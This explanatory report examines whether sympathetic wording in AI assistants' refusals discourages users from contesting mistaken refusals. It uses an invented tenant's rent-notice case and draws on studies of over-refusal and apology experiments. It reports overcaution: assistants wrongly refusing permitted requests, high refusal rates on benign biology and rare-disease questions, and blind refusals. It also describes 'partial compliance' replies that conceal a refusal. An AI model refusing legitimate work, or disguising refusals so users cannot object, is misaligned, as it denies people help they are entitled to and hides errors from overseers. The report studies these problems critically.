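# Warm wording in AI refusals: is it manipulation that discourages justified objections?

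## What a softened refusal is and what is said against it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do most of what people ask, but they sometimes refuse all or part of a request. A softened refusal is one that also expresses regret, sympathy, reluctance or concern. Many refusals are like this. The assistant may say that it is sorry, that it wishes it could help, or that the user's situation sounds hard. People refuse one another in much the same way, and at first sight it is simple courtesy.

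The case against softened refusals starts from the refusals that are mistaken. Someone who runs into one can legitimately object by arguing back, supplying a fact the system lacked, rating the reply down, complaining to the company or filing an appeal. If warm wording makes people less inclined to object, some mistakes that a plainer reply would have brought to light survive, even though nobody has shown the user that the refusal was right. A critic may call this manipulation, a word philosophers use for influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that they usually find objectionable. Experiments can test whether the wording has that effect, but whether the effect would amount to manipulation is a separate question for moral philosophy.

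### The parts of a refusal

Every refusal contains a decision not to do some or all of what the user asked. It may also contain a reason, recourse (what the user can do next to have the decision changed or to get the help elsewhere), and expressed feeling. Any of these three can appear without the others. For example, "No" is a decision alone, while "I'm sorry, I'd love to, but no" adds feeling but gives no reason.

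A user needs the reason for a refusal to judge whether it is mistaken, and needs recourse to do anything about it. Expressions of feeling help with neither, but they can reassure the user that the request caused no offence, which has some value when the subject is embarrassing or frightening.

In AI research, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the statement of refusal ("I can't help with that") and the rationale. It compares models trained on examples containing both parts with models trained on examples containing only the rationale. A developer can therefore add or drop a part on purpose. The paper's human raters followed instructions to count a reply as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted, so a pleasant tone alone would not change how they classified it.

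### Why people soften a refusal

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the image of themselves that people claim in front of others, and "facework" for the effort they put into protecting their own face and other people's. In a 1987 book on politeness, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson divided face into positive face, the wish to have one's self-image valued, and negative face, the wish to act free from imposition. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI systems in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They start from the observation that a refusal threatens both kinds of face, because it rejects what the requester expected and blocks what the requester was about to do.

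People who refuse a request tend to apologise, hedge and explain to make up for it, giving up a little of their own face to protect the other person's. The explanation also affects who takes the blame. "I don't know how" puts it on the speaker, "Head office won't let me" on a third party, and "that would be a rotten thing to do" on the person who asked.

The theory suggests why a soft refusal might be hard to contest. An objection threatens face too, since it criticises whoever refused, and it feels ungracious to criticise someone who has just apologised. This is an inference from the theory, and it may not apply to software. A clerk who apologises lowers herself slightly before the customer, who may feel that he owes her something for it. It is much less clear who loses face when a program attaches the same apology to every request it turns down, but people may still respond politely out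 of habit.

### The rent letter

This report uses one invented case throughout. A tenant's heating has been broken for three weeks, and the landlord has ignored two written requests to repair it. Local law lets tenants in this position withhold rent once they have given written notice. The tenant asks an AI assistant to help draft the notice, but the assistant declines because it wrongly treats withholding rent as illegal there. Its developer wants it to help with lawful letters and decline unlawful ones, and that standard is sound.

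It could put the refusal in any of four ways.

- Wording A, bare: "I can't help with this letter."
- Wording B, with reason and recourse but no warmth: "I can't help with this letter. Withholding rent is illegal where you live. If you think that is a mistake, paste in the law you are relying on and I will look at it again. A local tenants' advice service can also check the law and help you write the notice."
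- Wording C, with warmth only: "I'm so sorry, but I can't help with this letter. I really wish I could. Three weeks without heating sounds miserable."
- Wording D, with warmth, reason and recourse: "I'm so sorry, but I can't help with this letter. I really wish I could. Three weeks without heating sounds miserable. Withholding rent is illegal where you live. If you think that is a mistake, paste in the law you are relying on and I will look at it again. A local tenants' advice service can also check the law and help you write the notice."

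The same wrong decision appears in all four. C and D are A and B with the same warmth added, so comparing A with C and B with D isolates the effect of the warmth.

The reason given in B and D is false, but it is the most useful sentence in either reply because the tenant can check it. A tenant who has read the statute will see the error immediately, and one who has not can look it up. Under A and C, the tenant cannot tell whether the assistant refused because it misread the law, because of the request's tone, or because a filter reacted to the word "withhold". However, a flat statement that something is illegal may persuade a tenant to give up a right, perhaps more effectively than any amount of sympathy. That harm would come from the false information and is as great in B as in D, whereas the complaint about softening concerns what the warm sentences add.

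### How AI systems refuse now

In an August 2026 paper, Li and colleagues found that the apology familiar from chatbots in 2024 has nearly vanished from refusals by the two largest American developers' models, at least when the request is harmful. They gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, a few of which were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts covered 14 categories, from violent crime and self-harm to defamation and specialised advice. Another model, GPT-5.5, classified the 3,200 replies. As a check, two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs 97% of the time on whether a refusal contained an apology.

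Their scheme has three layers. The first records the action: full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. The second records the reason given for non-compliance, which may be missing ("bare") or may appeal to the system's lack of capacity, its developer's policy, or ethics, which includes harm and illegality. The third records the form of the refusal, which is explicit or implicit and may include any of eleven additions, such as an apology, a hedge, an expression of empathy, a negative judgement on the request, an offer of other help, or the other help itself.

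The models declined in 77% of cases. Of those refusals, 70% rested on ethical grounds, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited a lack of capacity. Nine in ten were explicit, and the coding found no hedges. Most models judged the request and then moved on to something else rather than softening the refusal. On average, 55% of refusals offered other help and 39% supplied some.

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. For ten of them, the table gives the percentage of refusals that had each feature, as counted by Li and colleagues.

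| Model | Apology or regret | Empathy | No reason given | Negative judgement on the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 7 | 92 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 14 | 23 | 55 |
| GPT-5.3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40 | 15 | 1 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 14 | 8 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 35 | 5 | 91 |
| Grok 4.20 | 25 | 11 | 10 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 5 | 77 | 11 |
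| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 20 | 18 | 72 |

Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%. OpenAI's models also came to give reasons more often. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and apologised in 94%, so at least 85% must have combined an apology with no reason. Most were the same stock sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request," which is a short version of wording C with very little warmth. GPT-5.3 and the recent Claude models nearly always give a reason and hardly ever apologise. This makes them closer to wording B, though their reason is usually that the user has asked for something bad.

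The old apologies were a design decision. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes the features that OpenAI rewarded in training. A "hard" refusal had to include a short apology and a plain statement that the model could not comply. A "soft" refusal, meant for someone who asks how to kill themselves, for example, had to include an "empathetic apology" that acknowledged the user's emotional state. The same rules marked threats and insults as unacceptable. It is less clear why the apologies later disappeared. Li and colleagues leave open whether the developers wanted firmer refusals or got them as a side effect of training for something else.

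Empathy has held up better than apology, but the label covers some odd cases. It was most common in replies about suicide and self-harm, as one would hope, but it also appeared in 23% of refusals about sex-related crimes. When a user asked where to stab someone in order to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues think such replies diagnose the user in kind words, and they suspect that a user who feels condemned may contest the refusal more. They did not test this, but if they are right, words of concern can provoke objections as well as quiet them.

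The study is limited as evidence about wrong refusals because its prompts were harmful ones. Most of the refusals it counted were presumably correct, and it would be good if an apology discouraged people from arguing with those. The category closest to the rent letter is specialised advice, where the models declined only 47% of the time, on just ten prompts. The study also did not look at the assistants that airlines, banks and letting agencies build on top of these models. A company can instruct its assistant to be as apologetic as it likes, so apologies may well be common there. The study measured only text, not users' reactions to it. Its scheme also leaves out half of what recourse means, since it records offers of different help but not whether a reply explains how to get the decision itself changed.

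### Refusals that are wrong

This matters mainly because AI systems sometimes refuse requests they should accept. A refusal is wrong if the system's own standards, correctly applied to the facts, would not support it, or if the standard itself is indefensible. The refusal in the rent letter example is wrong for the first reason.

Researchers call errors of that kind over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Their older tests use prompts that merely sound bad, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and current models rarely refuse them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (September 2026) reports that the models it examined refused between 0.4 and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, the best known of these sets. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to be harder, the same models refused between 15.2 and 45.2%. Anthropic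 reports that its Claude Opus 5 over-refuses about as little as any recent model. This is compatible with the FalseReject results, because the rate depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested, and none of these studies drew them at random from what people really ask. The figures show that wrong refusals still happen and that some topics attract them, but not how likely an ordinary user is to meet one.

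Biology is one of those topics. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign research requests, though that figure rests on 12 prompts tried five times each. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions from a benchmark on rare diseases, while three other models refused none. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one version of the task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, even though the order of the options cannot make the question dangerous.

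In several of these cases the user would have seen no wording. All of Fable 5's refusals on the rare-disease questions came back as an error code with an empty reply, and Opus 5.5's refusals came from a filter that gives no reason. The September paper separates such blocks from refusals that the model writes. On one hard set of harmless prompts, a filter stopped 17.4% of requests to Opus 5 and the model declined another 6.2%, so the filter accounted for almost three quarters of the total. The dispute about softening therefore doesn't apply to a sizeable part of the over-refusal problem.

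A refusal can also be wrong because it rests on a bad standard. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) argue in *Blind Refusal* that many do. They use "blind refusal" to mean the habit of declining to help someone break a rule without considering whether the rule deserves obedience. They generated 1,290 requests for help in evading rules made by governments, employers, schools, landlords and others. Some of the rules were sound and served as a control. The rest were undermined because the authority had no right to make the rule, its content was unjust or absurd, it was applied unfairly, or the user had an excellent reason for an exception. An automatic check removed cases where the injustice was debatable.

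The 18 model configurations refused 75.4% of the requests to get round the defective rules. Pattison and colleagues then excluded cases in which helping would have meant teaching something dangerous, such as how to defeat a lock or a security system, and the models still refused 59.6% of the remaining requests. The quality of the rule did matter, since the models helped with only 4.2% of requests to evade sound ones. According to the model used to judge the replies, more than half of the refusals discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. Human reviewers thought this model identified such discussion too readily, so the true share is probably lower.

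In one of the landlord cases, a landlord makes his tenants report suspicious activity through an app and tells one of them to watch the Somali family in 3B. The tenant wants the app to send "all clear" reports automatically. GPT-5.4 nano declined, on the ground that these would be false records, and offered to help the tenant deal with the matter lawfully.

One can despise the landlord and still think that a company is entitled to stop its product from faking reports on the word of an anonymous user. The 59.6% figure measures how often the models refused to help people evade bad rules, and only a reader who thinks the models should have helped will count those refusals as wrong. Pattison and colleagues also include what they call deflections, which are replies that offer sympathy, general information or other channels but leave the user unable to do what they asked. They do not report how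 often the sympathy appeared or how it would have affected the people reading it.

The rent letter would not have made it into their collection. They excluded every case in which the user had no need to break a rule, because a model could simply reply that what the user wanted to do was allowed. The rent letter is the easier example to argue from, because we can see that the tenant should have got the letter without settling when it is right to disobey a landlord.

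Such refusals can be kindly worded. Li and colleagues calibrated their coding with examples that included a request for a tweet in favour of legal and safe abortion. The reply from Llama 2, an older model, included the words "I understand your passion for this topic, but I'm afraid I cannot". Another model of the same period also used the word "afraid" when it declined to write a persuasive email on behalf of atheism. Both requests were for ordinary political or religious advocacy.

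### The charge

The objection to softened refusals has four premises.

1. Some refusals are wrong, and objections help to expose them.
2. Softening lowers the rate of objection, including objection to wrong refusals.
3. It does so without giving the user a reason to accept the refusal.
4. Influence of this kind is manipulation, and presumptively wrong.

Softening a refusal is therefore wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, such as the comfort it brings to a person in distress.

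The first half of premise 1 is secure. The second half depends on what an objection can achieve, which in conversation is a good deal, because the system that refused may change its answer on the spot. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on tests by Anthropic, finds a small rise in refusals of benign requests acceptable, partly because users have generally been able to persuade Claude to help. That reason holds only if users object. A tenant who is refused a letter can get it by pasting in the statute, but not if they thank the assistant for its kindness and close the window. Complaints and low ratings work more slowly, and only if somebody at the company reads them.

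According to Premise 2, warm wording causes dampening, which means that people object less often to the same decision, given for the same reasons. An assistant doesn't know which of its refusals are wrong, so it cannot limit dampening to the correct ones, and if the apology makes users less likely to object, that includes the tenant.

Premise 3 looks right for wording C, because "I really wish I could" has no bearing on whether withholding rent is legal. D is a harder case for the critic, because it gives the tenant the reason and the recourse along with the warmth. Someone who accepts the charge against C may reasonably hesitate to extend it to D.

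The argument's moral force depends on premise 4, which is also the premise most open to doubt. A comfortable waiting room makes people less quarrelsome without giving them reasons, yet few would call it manipulative. A defender of premise 4 has to explain how the apology differs. The premise also leaves out intent. OpenAI's 2024 rule required the apology in every hard refusal, whether the refusal was right or wrong, and it may have been intended only as good manners.

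## What it means to dampen a legitimate objection

Premise 2 of the charge is that warm wording makes people object less often. Testing this requires deciding what counts as an objection and what to compare the number of objections with.

### Ways of objecting

The easiest place to object is inside the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of negative feedback in users' replies to chatbots: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out. The tenant in the rent letter could object in any of these ways, by asking for "a formal notice about my heating" instead, telling the assistant that it is mistaken, pasting in the statute, or asking which law it is referring to.

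Replies like these are the best way to get a single case corrected, but unless the developer collects such exchanges and learns from them, the next tenant with broken heating will get the same refusal.

Rewording a request may or may not be an objection. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) uses "recourse" in a narrow sense, for people who accept that a decision was correct but still want a different result, and "contestability" for people who think the decision was mistaken. Under this distinction, a tenant who rewords her request to get around what she thinks is an error has objected, while one who rewords it because she now believes that withholding rent is illegal has not, even though the two messages may look identical.

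Users can inform the developer through ratings, complaints and appeals. A low rating shows that something displeased the user but not what, whereas in a written complaint the user can name the law the assistant got wrong. In an appeal, the user asks someone else for a fresh decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that private companies have a separate internal unit for appeals, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. Few people would go that far over a letter about heating, but they might if the assistant belonged to their bank or insurer.

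People can also warn others. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recommends platforms for reporting harm, shared templates for complaints, and class actions, because many affected people lack the money or knowledge to contest a decision alone. A tenant who posts on a renters' forum that the assistant has the law wrong may help other tenants even if the assistant's developer never finds out.

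### Voice and exit

Many people who disagree with a refusal never object to it. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called it voice when customers complain in the hope that the organisation will improve, and exit when they leave. An objection is a form of voice, whereas a tenant who closes the chat window and rings an advice service has chosen exit.

Exit may do the tenant little harm if the advice service drafts the notice the same day. But the developer learns much less from exit than from a complaint, because a conversation that stops after a refusal looks the same whether the user was satisfied, gave up or went elsewhere. Hirschman also worried that the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

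*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users either escalate or stop interacting when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word. If warm wording leads fewer users to escalate, some may have accepted the refusal and others may have left. The developer therefore can't determine from a fall in objections how many users are satisfied.

Hirschman's theory also gives a reason to expect the opposite. He thought loyalty to an organisation could make people stay and complain when they would otherwise have left. If a kind tone gives users some attachment to the assistant, a warm refusal may draw more objections than a cold one.

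### The measure of dampening

Dampening is the rate of objection under neutral wording minus the rate under warm wording. In the rent letter, that means A against C, or B against D. Wrong and correct refusals need separate calculations:

- dampening for wrong refusals = share of wrongly refused users who object under neutral wording − share who object under warm wording
- dampening for correct refusals = share of correctly refused users who object under neutral wording − share who object under warm wording

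The first figure measures the loss of legitimate objections. A positive second figure is usually a benefit, since it means fewer people spend time on arguments they ought to lose.

An invented example shows why a single overall figure is not enough. Suppose an assistant issues 1,000 refusals, 300 of them wrong. Under neutral wording, 40% of the wrongly refused users and 20% of the others object, which makes 120 legitimate objections and 140 unfounded ones. The table shows what could happen when the developer adds warmth.

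| Effect of the warm wording (invented figures) | Objections to wrong refusals | Objections to correct refusals | Valid share of all objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 140 | 46% |
| Halves both rates | 60 | 70 | 46% |
| Cuts only objections to correct refusals, to 5% | 120 | 35 | 77% |
| Cuts only objections to wrong refusals, to 20% | 60 | 140 | 30% |

If warmth halves both objection rates, 60 legitimate objections are lost, but the valid share stays at 46% because it depends on the proportion of wrong refusals and the ratio between the two rates, which hasn't changed. A developer who tracks only the valid share would miss the loss. One who also tracks the total would see it fall from 260 to 130, but better refusals would also reduce objections, so the developer may mistake the drop for an improvement.

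If warmth cuts only the objections to correct refusals, no legitimate objection disappears and the valid share rises to 77%. Whoever reads the complaints would have fewer to read and would find just as many mistakes. A defender of softened refusals would hope for this result. If warmth cuts only the objections to wrong refusals, the valid share drops to 30%, and the developer might conclude that its refusals have become more accurate even though it is making as many mistakes as before.

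How much the missing 60 objections matter depends on what they would have achieved. If all 300 wrong refusals came from a single error about one region's tenancy law, 60 complaints would probably expose it about as well as 120. If they came from 300 unrelated errors, each missing complaint could leave another error in place. Inside the conversation, a few objections can't substitute for many, because one tenant's successful argument doesn't get another tenant her letter.

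A small dampening figure may also mean that hardly anyone objected even without the warmth. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* points out that people can contest a decision only if they know that they may and how to do it, and wording A gives the tenant neither piece of information. If only 3% of users object to A, the warmth in C can reduce objections by at most three percentage points, so a small reduction would be poor evidence that the warmth is harmless. B invites the tenant to paste in the law, so more people are likely to object to it, and the warmth in D could reduce objections by more.

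### How warmth could reduce objections

Warm wording might make the user less angry, change what they believe about the refusal, or make it feel unkind to keep objecting. These effects could occur together, but they would do different amounts of harm.

The evidence that a polite chatbot makes people less angry is fairly good, though it comes from advice rather than refusals. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine telling a chatbot that they were about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. The chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles. On a scale from 1 to 7, average anger was 2.45 after a direct correction ("You should not...") and 1.73 after a polite one, and the sense that the message threatened their freedom was 2.75 and 2.00 respectively. However, the two styles differed in more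 than tone, because the polite chatbot made a suggestion where the direct one gave an order. A refusal can't be turned into a suggestion, since the assistant is still withholding what the user asked for.

It is unclear whether calming users down would make them drop legitimate objections. People with a good case still have it once they are calm, so the objections that disappear may come mostly from people who had no grounds beyond annoyance. But looking up a statute takes effort, and anger may motivate a tenant to do it. Calming users down therefore poses the greatest risk to those who are in the right but don't yet know it.

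Changes in belief seem more dangerous than changes in mood, because a tenant who comes to believe that a wrong refusal is correct or final has no reason to object later either. "I really wish I could" suggests that something outside the assistant's control prevents it from helping. A tenant who thinks so will see no point in arguing, even though the assistant would change its answer if she pasted in the law. Warmth may also make an assistant seem well-meaning and therefore more likely to be right. The polite messages that Cox and colleagues tested scored 3.44 for persuasiveness and the direct ones 2.62, which fits this idea, but those messages argued for sensible things such as eating vegetables.

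The idea that it would feel unkind to press on comes from the theory of face. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Johnson and others that offers weak evidence against it. People who turned down a friend's request with words such as "could" and "may" seemed polite, but this did not necessarily deter the friend from asking again. If politeness doesn't stop people from persisting with friends, it is hard to see why it would with software. But a modal verb softens a refusal only slightly, and an expression of sympathy might have more effect.

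An experimenter could tell these explanations apart. If people hold back out of kindness, warmth should have little effect on whether they appeal to a human reviewer, because doing so isn't rude to the assistant. If they hold back because the refusal seems final, the effect should shrink in D, where the tenant learns how to get the decision changed. If warmth works by reducing anger, the difference between the wordings should fade when people get the chance to object an hour later, since by then those who read the neutral version will have calmed down too.

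### What studies of chatbot refusals have measured

Liu and colleagues examined two public collections of chats with AI systems. From each, they sampled 1,000 replies that drew negative feedback, 1,000 that drew positive feedback and 1,000 at random. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the replies in one collection and less than 1% in the other, and they were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. This implies that refused users were about as likely as other users to complain in their next message. But a sample of 1,000 with a refusal rate below 1% contains fewer than ten refusals, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

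Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a much larger dataset of 489,283 pairs, each containing an assistant's answer and the user's next message. A language model labelled each message according to whether the user accepted the answer, checked it by asking for grounds or confirmation, or challenged it by disputing it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that contained a claim or recommendation they could assess. In conversations where people were looking for information, refusals shifted the balance of replies from checking towards challenging. But the dataset excludes answers that received no reply, so a tenant who read the refusal and left would not appear in it. Neither study recorded whether a refusal was warm or right.

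In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran two early studies of refusal styles, one on refusals caused by technical limits and the other on refusals caused by policy. They compared a brief refusal that gave no reason with factual, diverting and opinionated refusals. Participants found the brief refusal the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, which steered them towards something else. These results are about the chatbots of that time, but later researchers borrowed the categories. The styles differ in what the reply contains, so comparing them can't show what an apology adds to a reply.

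Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier that identified 2,655 refusals on ethical grounds in 49,938 one-question comparisons. These refusals won 8% of the time, compared with 16% for refusals on technical grounds and 36% for ordinary answers. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers.

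Voting against a refusal is an objection that takes little effort, much like giving a low rating. In Pasch's data, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged some questions as unsafe, which gives a rough indication of whether refusing was right. Refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% when the question was flagged, compared with 7% and 55% when it wasn't. Users therefore seem somewhat more forgiving of refusals that are better justified. Part of the gap may arise because both models are more likely to refuse a flagged question, which would produce more ties and fewer losses. The flags are also a poor guide to which refusals are wrong, since an assistant can have good reasons to decline something outside the tool's categories.

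Among the ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate nine percentage points higher, and closer similarity to the user's question with a win rate 1.6 points higher. A longer refusal may contain a reason, an offer of other help, more sympathy or all three. Pasch leaves tone and politeness to future research.

The study that comes closest to separating wrong refusals from correct ones is by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 participants a question to put to a chatbot together with a motive for asking it. One question, for instance, asked for some classic jokes. The innocent motive was to compile a light-hearted coffee-table book, and the malicious one was to find jokes that could be turned against particular groups. Each participant rated eight replies, which made 3,840 ratings in all. The chatbot either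 complied fully or used one of four kinds of refusal:

- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that";
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a redirection to a related and safer topic;
- partial compliance, which is a vague, general answer that never states that the chatbot is refusing.

Some participants playing users with innocent motives were refused, as were some playing users with malicious motives. The first kind of refusal can be treated as wrong and the second as correct. Motive made little difference overall, but where it did matter, people playing a malicious user reacted more negatively to a refusal than people playing an innocent one. If objections followed the same pattern, correct refusals would attract more of them than wrong ones, and the number of complaints would be a poor guide to how often refusals were wrong. But the participants were playing a part, and Zheng and colleagues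 could not confirm that they kept to it.

Participants disliked partial compliance least. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusals, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it to designers. They also describe it as an illusion of compliance, which should bother anyone who cares about legitimate objections. A tenant who asked for a notice and received general advice about writing to landlords might never realise that the assistant had refused her, and so might never object. This isn't dampening in the strict sense, because the reply changes what the tenant knows about the decision as well as how it sounds, but it could well prevent more complaints than an apology would.

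The study offers some evidence that the form of a refusal affects beliefs. The kind of reply participants received strongly predicted what they thought was ethically appropriate for the chatbot to do, even after accounting for the motive. But the replies also differed in content. GPT-4o wrote them from definitions that mention reasons, alternatives and vagueness but not regret or sympathy.

Zheng and colleagues also tested five reward models, along with GPT-4o acting as a judge. Reward models score replies during training so that a chatbot learns to produce the ones that score well. Partial compliance often scored worst among the types of refusal, and several of the models scored direct refusals highest when the user had a malicious motive. The nine chatbots in the study also rarely used partial compliance. So in 2025 these scoring systems were not pushing chatbots towards the refusals that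 people found easiest to take. A developer that trained its reward model on satisfaction ratings like the participants' might get a different result.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording most tightly in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Their 599 participants each read 18 questions with an AI system's responses, which included correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, two or four refusals. Every refusal plainly stated that the system was unable to answer. Half of the participants who saw refusals also got a short reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

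When refusals were rare, adding a reason raised participants' satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale of 1 to 5. When refusals were twice as frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Warm phrases may similarly become less effective with repetition, so an experiment in which people read a single apology could overestimate its effect on people who see it every week. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones, so satisfaction is clearly a bad substitute for judging whether the system did the right thing.

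All of the refused questions had verified answers, which other participants saw. In that sense every refusal in the experiment was unnecessary, though the people who received one had no way of knowing this, so there are no correct refusals to compare with wrong ones. The experiment also varied reasons rather than warmth, and it gave participants a rating scale but no chance to contest the refusal.

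*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) varied the warmth of chatbot apologies, asking people to choose between rote, empathic and explanatory versions. When participants gave reasons, many said they valued an explanation, while a few complained of a placating or patronising tone. Their choices show which apology they preferred to read, but not whether any of the apologies would have stopped someone from objecting to a refusal.

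### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied only the warmth of a refusal, and none counted objections to wrong refusals separately from objections to correct ones. As far as this research goes, Premise 2 is therefore untested for AI refusals, although there are experiments on apologies to dissatisfied customers.

In a simple experiment, participants would play the tenant and have a short guide to the local law. Half would read that tenants may withhold rent after written notice, which would make the refusal wrong, and half would read that tenants may not, which would make it correct. The assistant would give everyone the same refusal, but a random half of each group would also get the warm sentences. Using both pairs, B and D and A and C, would show whether the effect depends on including a reason and recourse.

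Participants would need something at stake, or they would have no reason to object. They could earn a bonus for obtaining a letter the tenant is entitled to, while an appeal would take a few minutes. The experimenters would count appeals, arguments in the chat, and switches to another source of help that they had provided. They should wait until afterwards to ask participants about anger and whether the refusal seemed right or final, since asking earlier might prompt people to object.

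Such a study would have to be fairly large. If warmth cut objections to wrong refusals from 40% to 20%, as in the invented example, about 80 people in each group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take nearly 1,500 in each group. An experiment with 599 participants in four groups could reliably detect a drop of about 15 points but would probably miss a smaller one that still mattered for a system with millions of users.

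A developer could run a more realistic version on its own product by adding the warm sentences to a random half of refusals. It would not need to create wrong refusals, since enough occur already. But it would need experts to review a random sample of all refusals, including uncontested ones, because complaints would not include any legitimate objections that the warmth had prevented.

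## Experiments on whether an apology reduces complaints

Economists, psychologists and lawyers have studied whether an apology makes people complain less. The people they studied had late parcels, late taxi rides or broken bones to complain about, not refusals by an AI system. The results conflict, partly because the studies differed in what they counted as a complaint and in what else the apology contained.

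### Ratings on eBay

The strongest result for premise 2 comes from an online shop. For *The Power of Apology*, Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009) worked with a firm that made more than 10,000 sales a month on the German eBay site. Buyers could rate a sale as positive, neutral or negative, and a buyer and seller could then agree to delete the rating, which eBay allowed at the time. Between November 2007 and April 2008, the firm emailed all 632 customers who had left a neutral or negative rating and asked them to withdraw it. The firm chose at random whether each email offered an apology, €2.50 or €5. The average purchase cost about €23.

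Of the customers who received the apology, 44.8% withdrew their rating. Only 19.3% did so for €2.50 and 22.9% for €5.

The 44.8% can't be treated as the effect of saying sorry, because the firm never sent the request without either an apology or money. The apology email also referred to the customer's particular complaint and explained what had happened. In the example Abeler and colleagues print, the firm blames the manufacturer for sending the wrong goods and says it "had no direct influence on the delivery time". The emails offering money gave no explanation. Some customers may have withdrawn their rating because of the explanation, and others may have kept theirs because the money looked like a bribe. In terms of the rent letter, the experiment compared something like wording D with a message that had neither warmth nor a reason.

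Customers who had spent more were less willing to withdraw a rating for money, as one would expect, since €5 makes up for less of a large loss. Among those who got the apology, price made no detectable difference. This suggests that an apology may work about as well on people who lost a lot as on people who lost a little, which would be worrying if the same were true of wrong refusals. But only about 120 customers received the apology, too few to rule out a moderate effect of price.

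The withdrawn ratings had been useful to future buyers, who would have wanted to know that a parcel arrived late, whoever was to blame. Abeler and colleagues concluded that a rating system may not work well if customers can withdraw their ratings, and eBay had removed the option by the time they published.

### Spending at Uber

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports a far larger experiment, in which apologies had very little effect. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time. They studied 1.5 million riders whose trips had ended much later than the app predicted, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the trip, Uber emailed most of these riders an apology, a $5 coupon or both. A control group received nothing.

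The apology came in three versions. In the basic one, Uber wrote "we hate that your latest trip fell short". In another, it admitted that the bad estimate was its fault, and in the third, it promised that it was working on more reliable arrival times. None of the texts the researchers print contains the word "sorry".

Riders who got no email spent an average of $45.42 over the next week, and those who got the basic apology spent $45.86. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between riders, none of the three apologies had a reliable effect on that week's spending. After 84 days, riders who got only an apology were spending slightly less than riders who got nothing. The coupon raised spending by around 1.5% in the first week, even after subtracting its cost, and adding an apology to it made no clear difference. Halperin and colleagues cite a study of Via, another ride company, in which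 apologies without a coupon had no significant effect either.

Some riders had a second or third late trip, and the researchers randomly varied whether they received another apology. A third apology with a coupon reduced spending compared with stopping at two, while a third apology without a coupon had no significant effect. The researchers argue that an apology works as a promise to do better, so a company that apologises and then fails again looks worse than one that never apologised.

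Only about 30% of riders opened such emails, so the experiment underestimates the effect of reading an apology. A user who reads a refusal will almost certainly see the apology in it.

More importantly, the Uber experiment measured spending, whereas the eBay study measured bad ratings. Spending shows whether customers leave, which Hirschman calls exit, while a bad rating is a form of what he calls voice. An apology could stop riders from complaining without making them more willing to take another Uber. The company used the number of support tickets each rider had filed before the experiment to make the groups comparable, but the paper does not report whether the apologies changed how many they filed afterwards.

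Halperin and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from those on eBay. The first is that customers lose almost nothing by changing a rating but have to pay for another ride. The second is that the eBay firm offered money in exchange for deleting the rating, while Uber's coupon was a gift. If the first reason is right, apologies have the most influence over things people don't much mind doing either way, such as rating a chatbot's reply. They would probably have less influence over whether someone appeals to a bank's complaints department, although the effort of appealing may put people off whether or not anyone has apologised.

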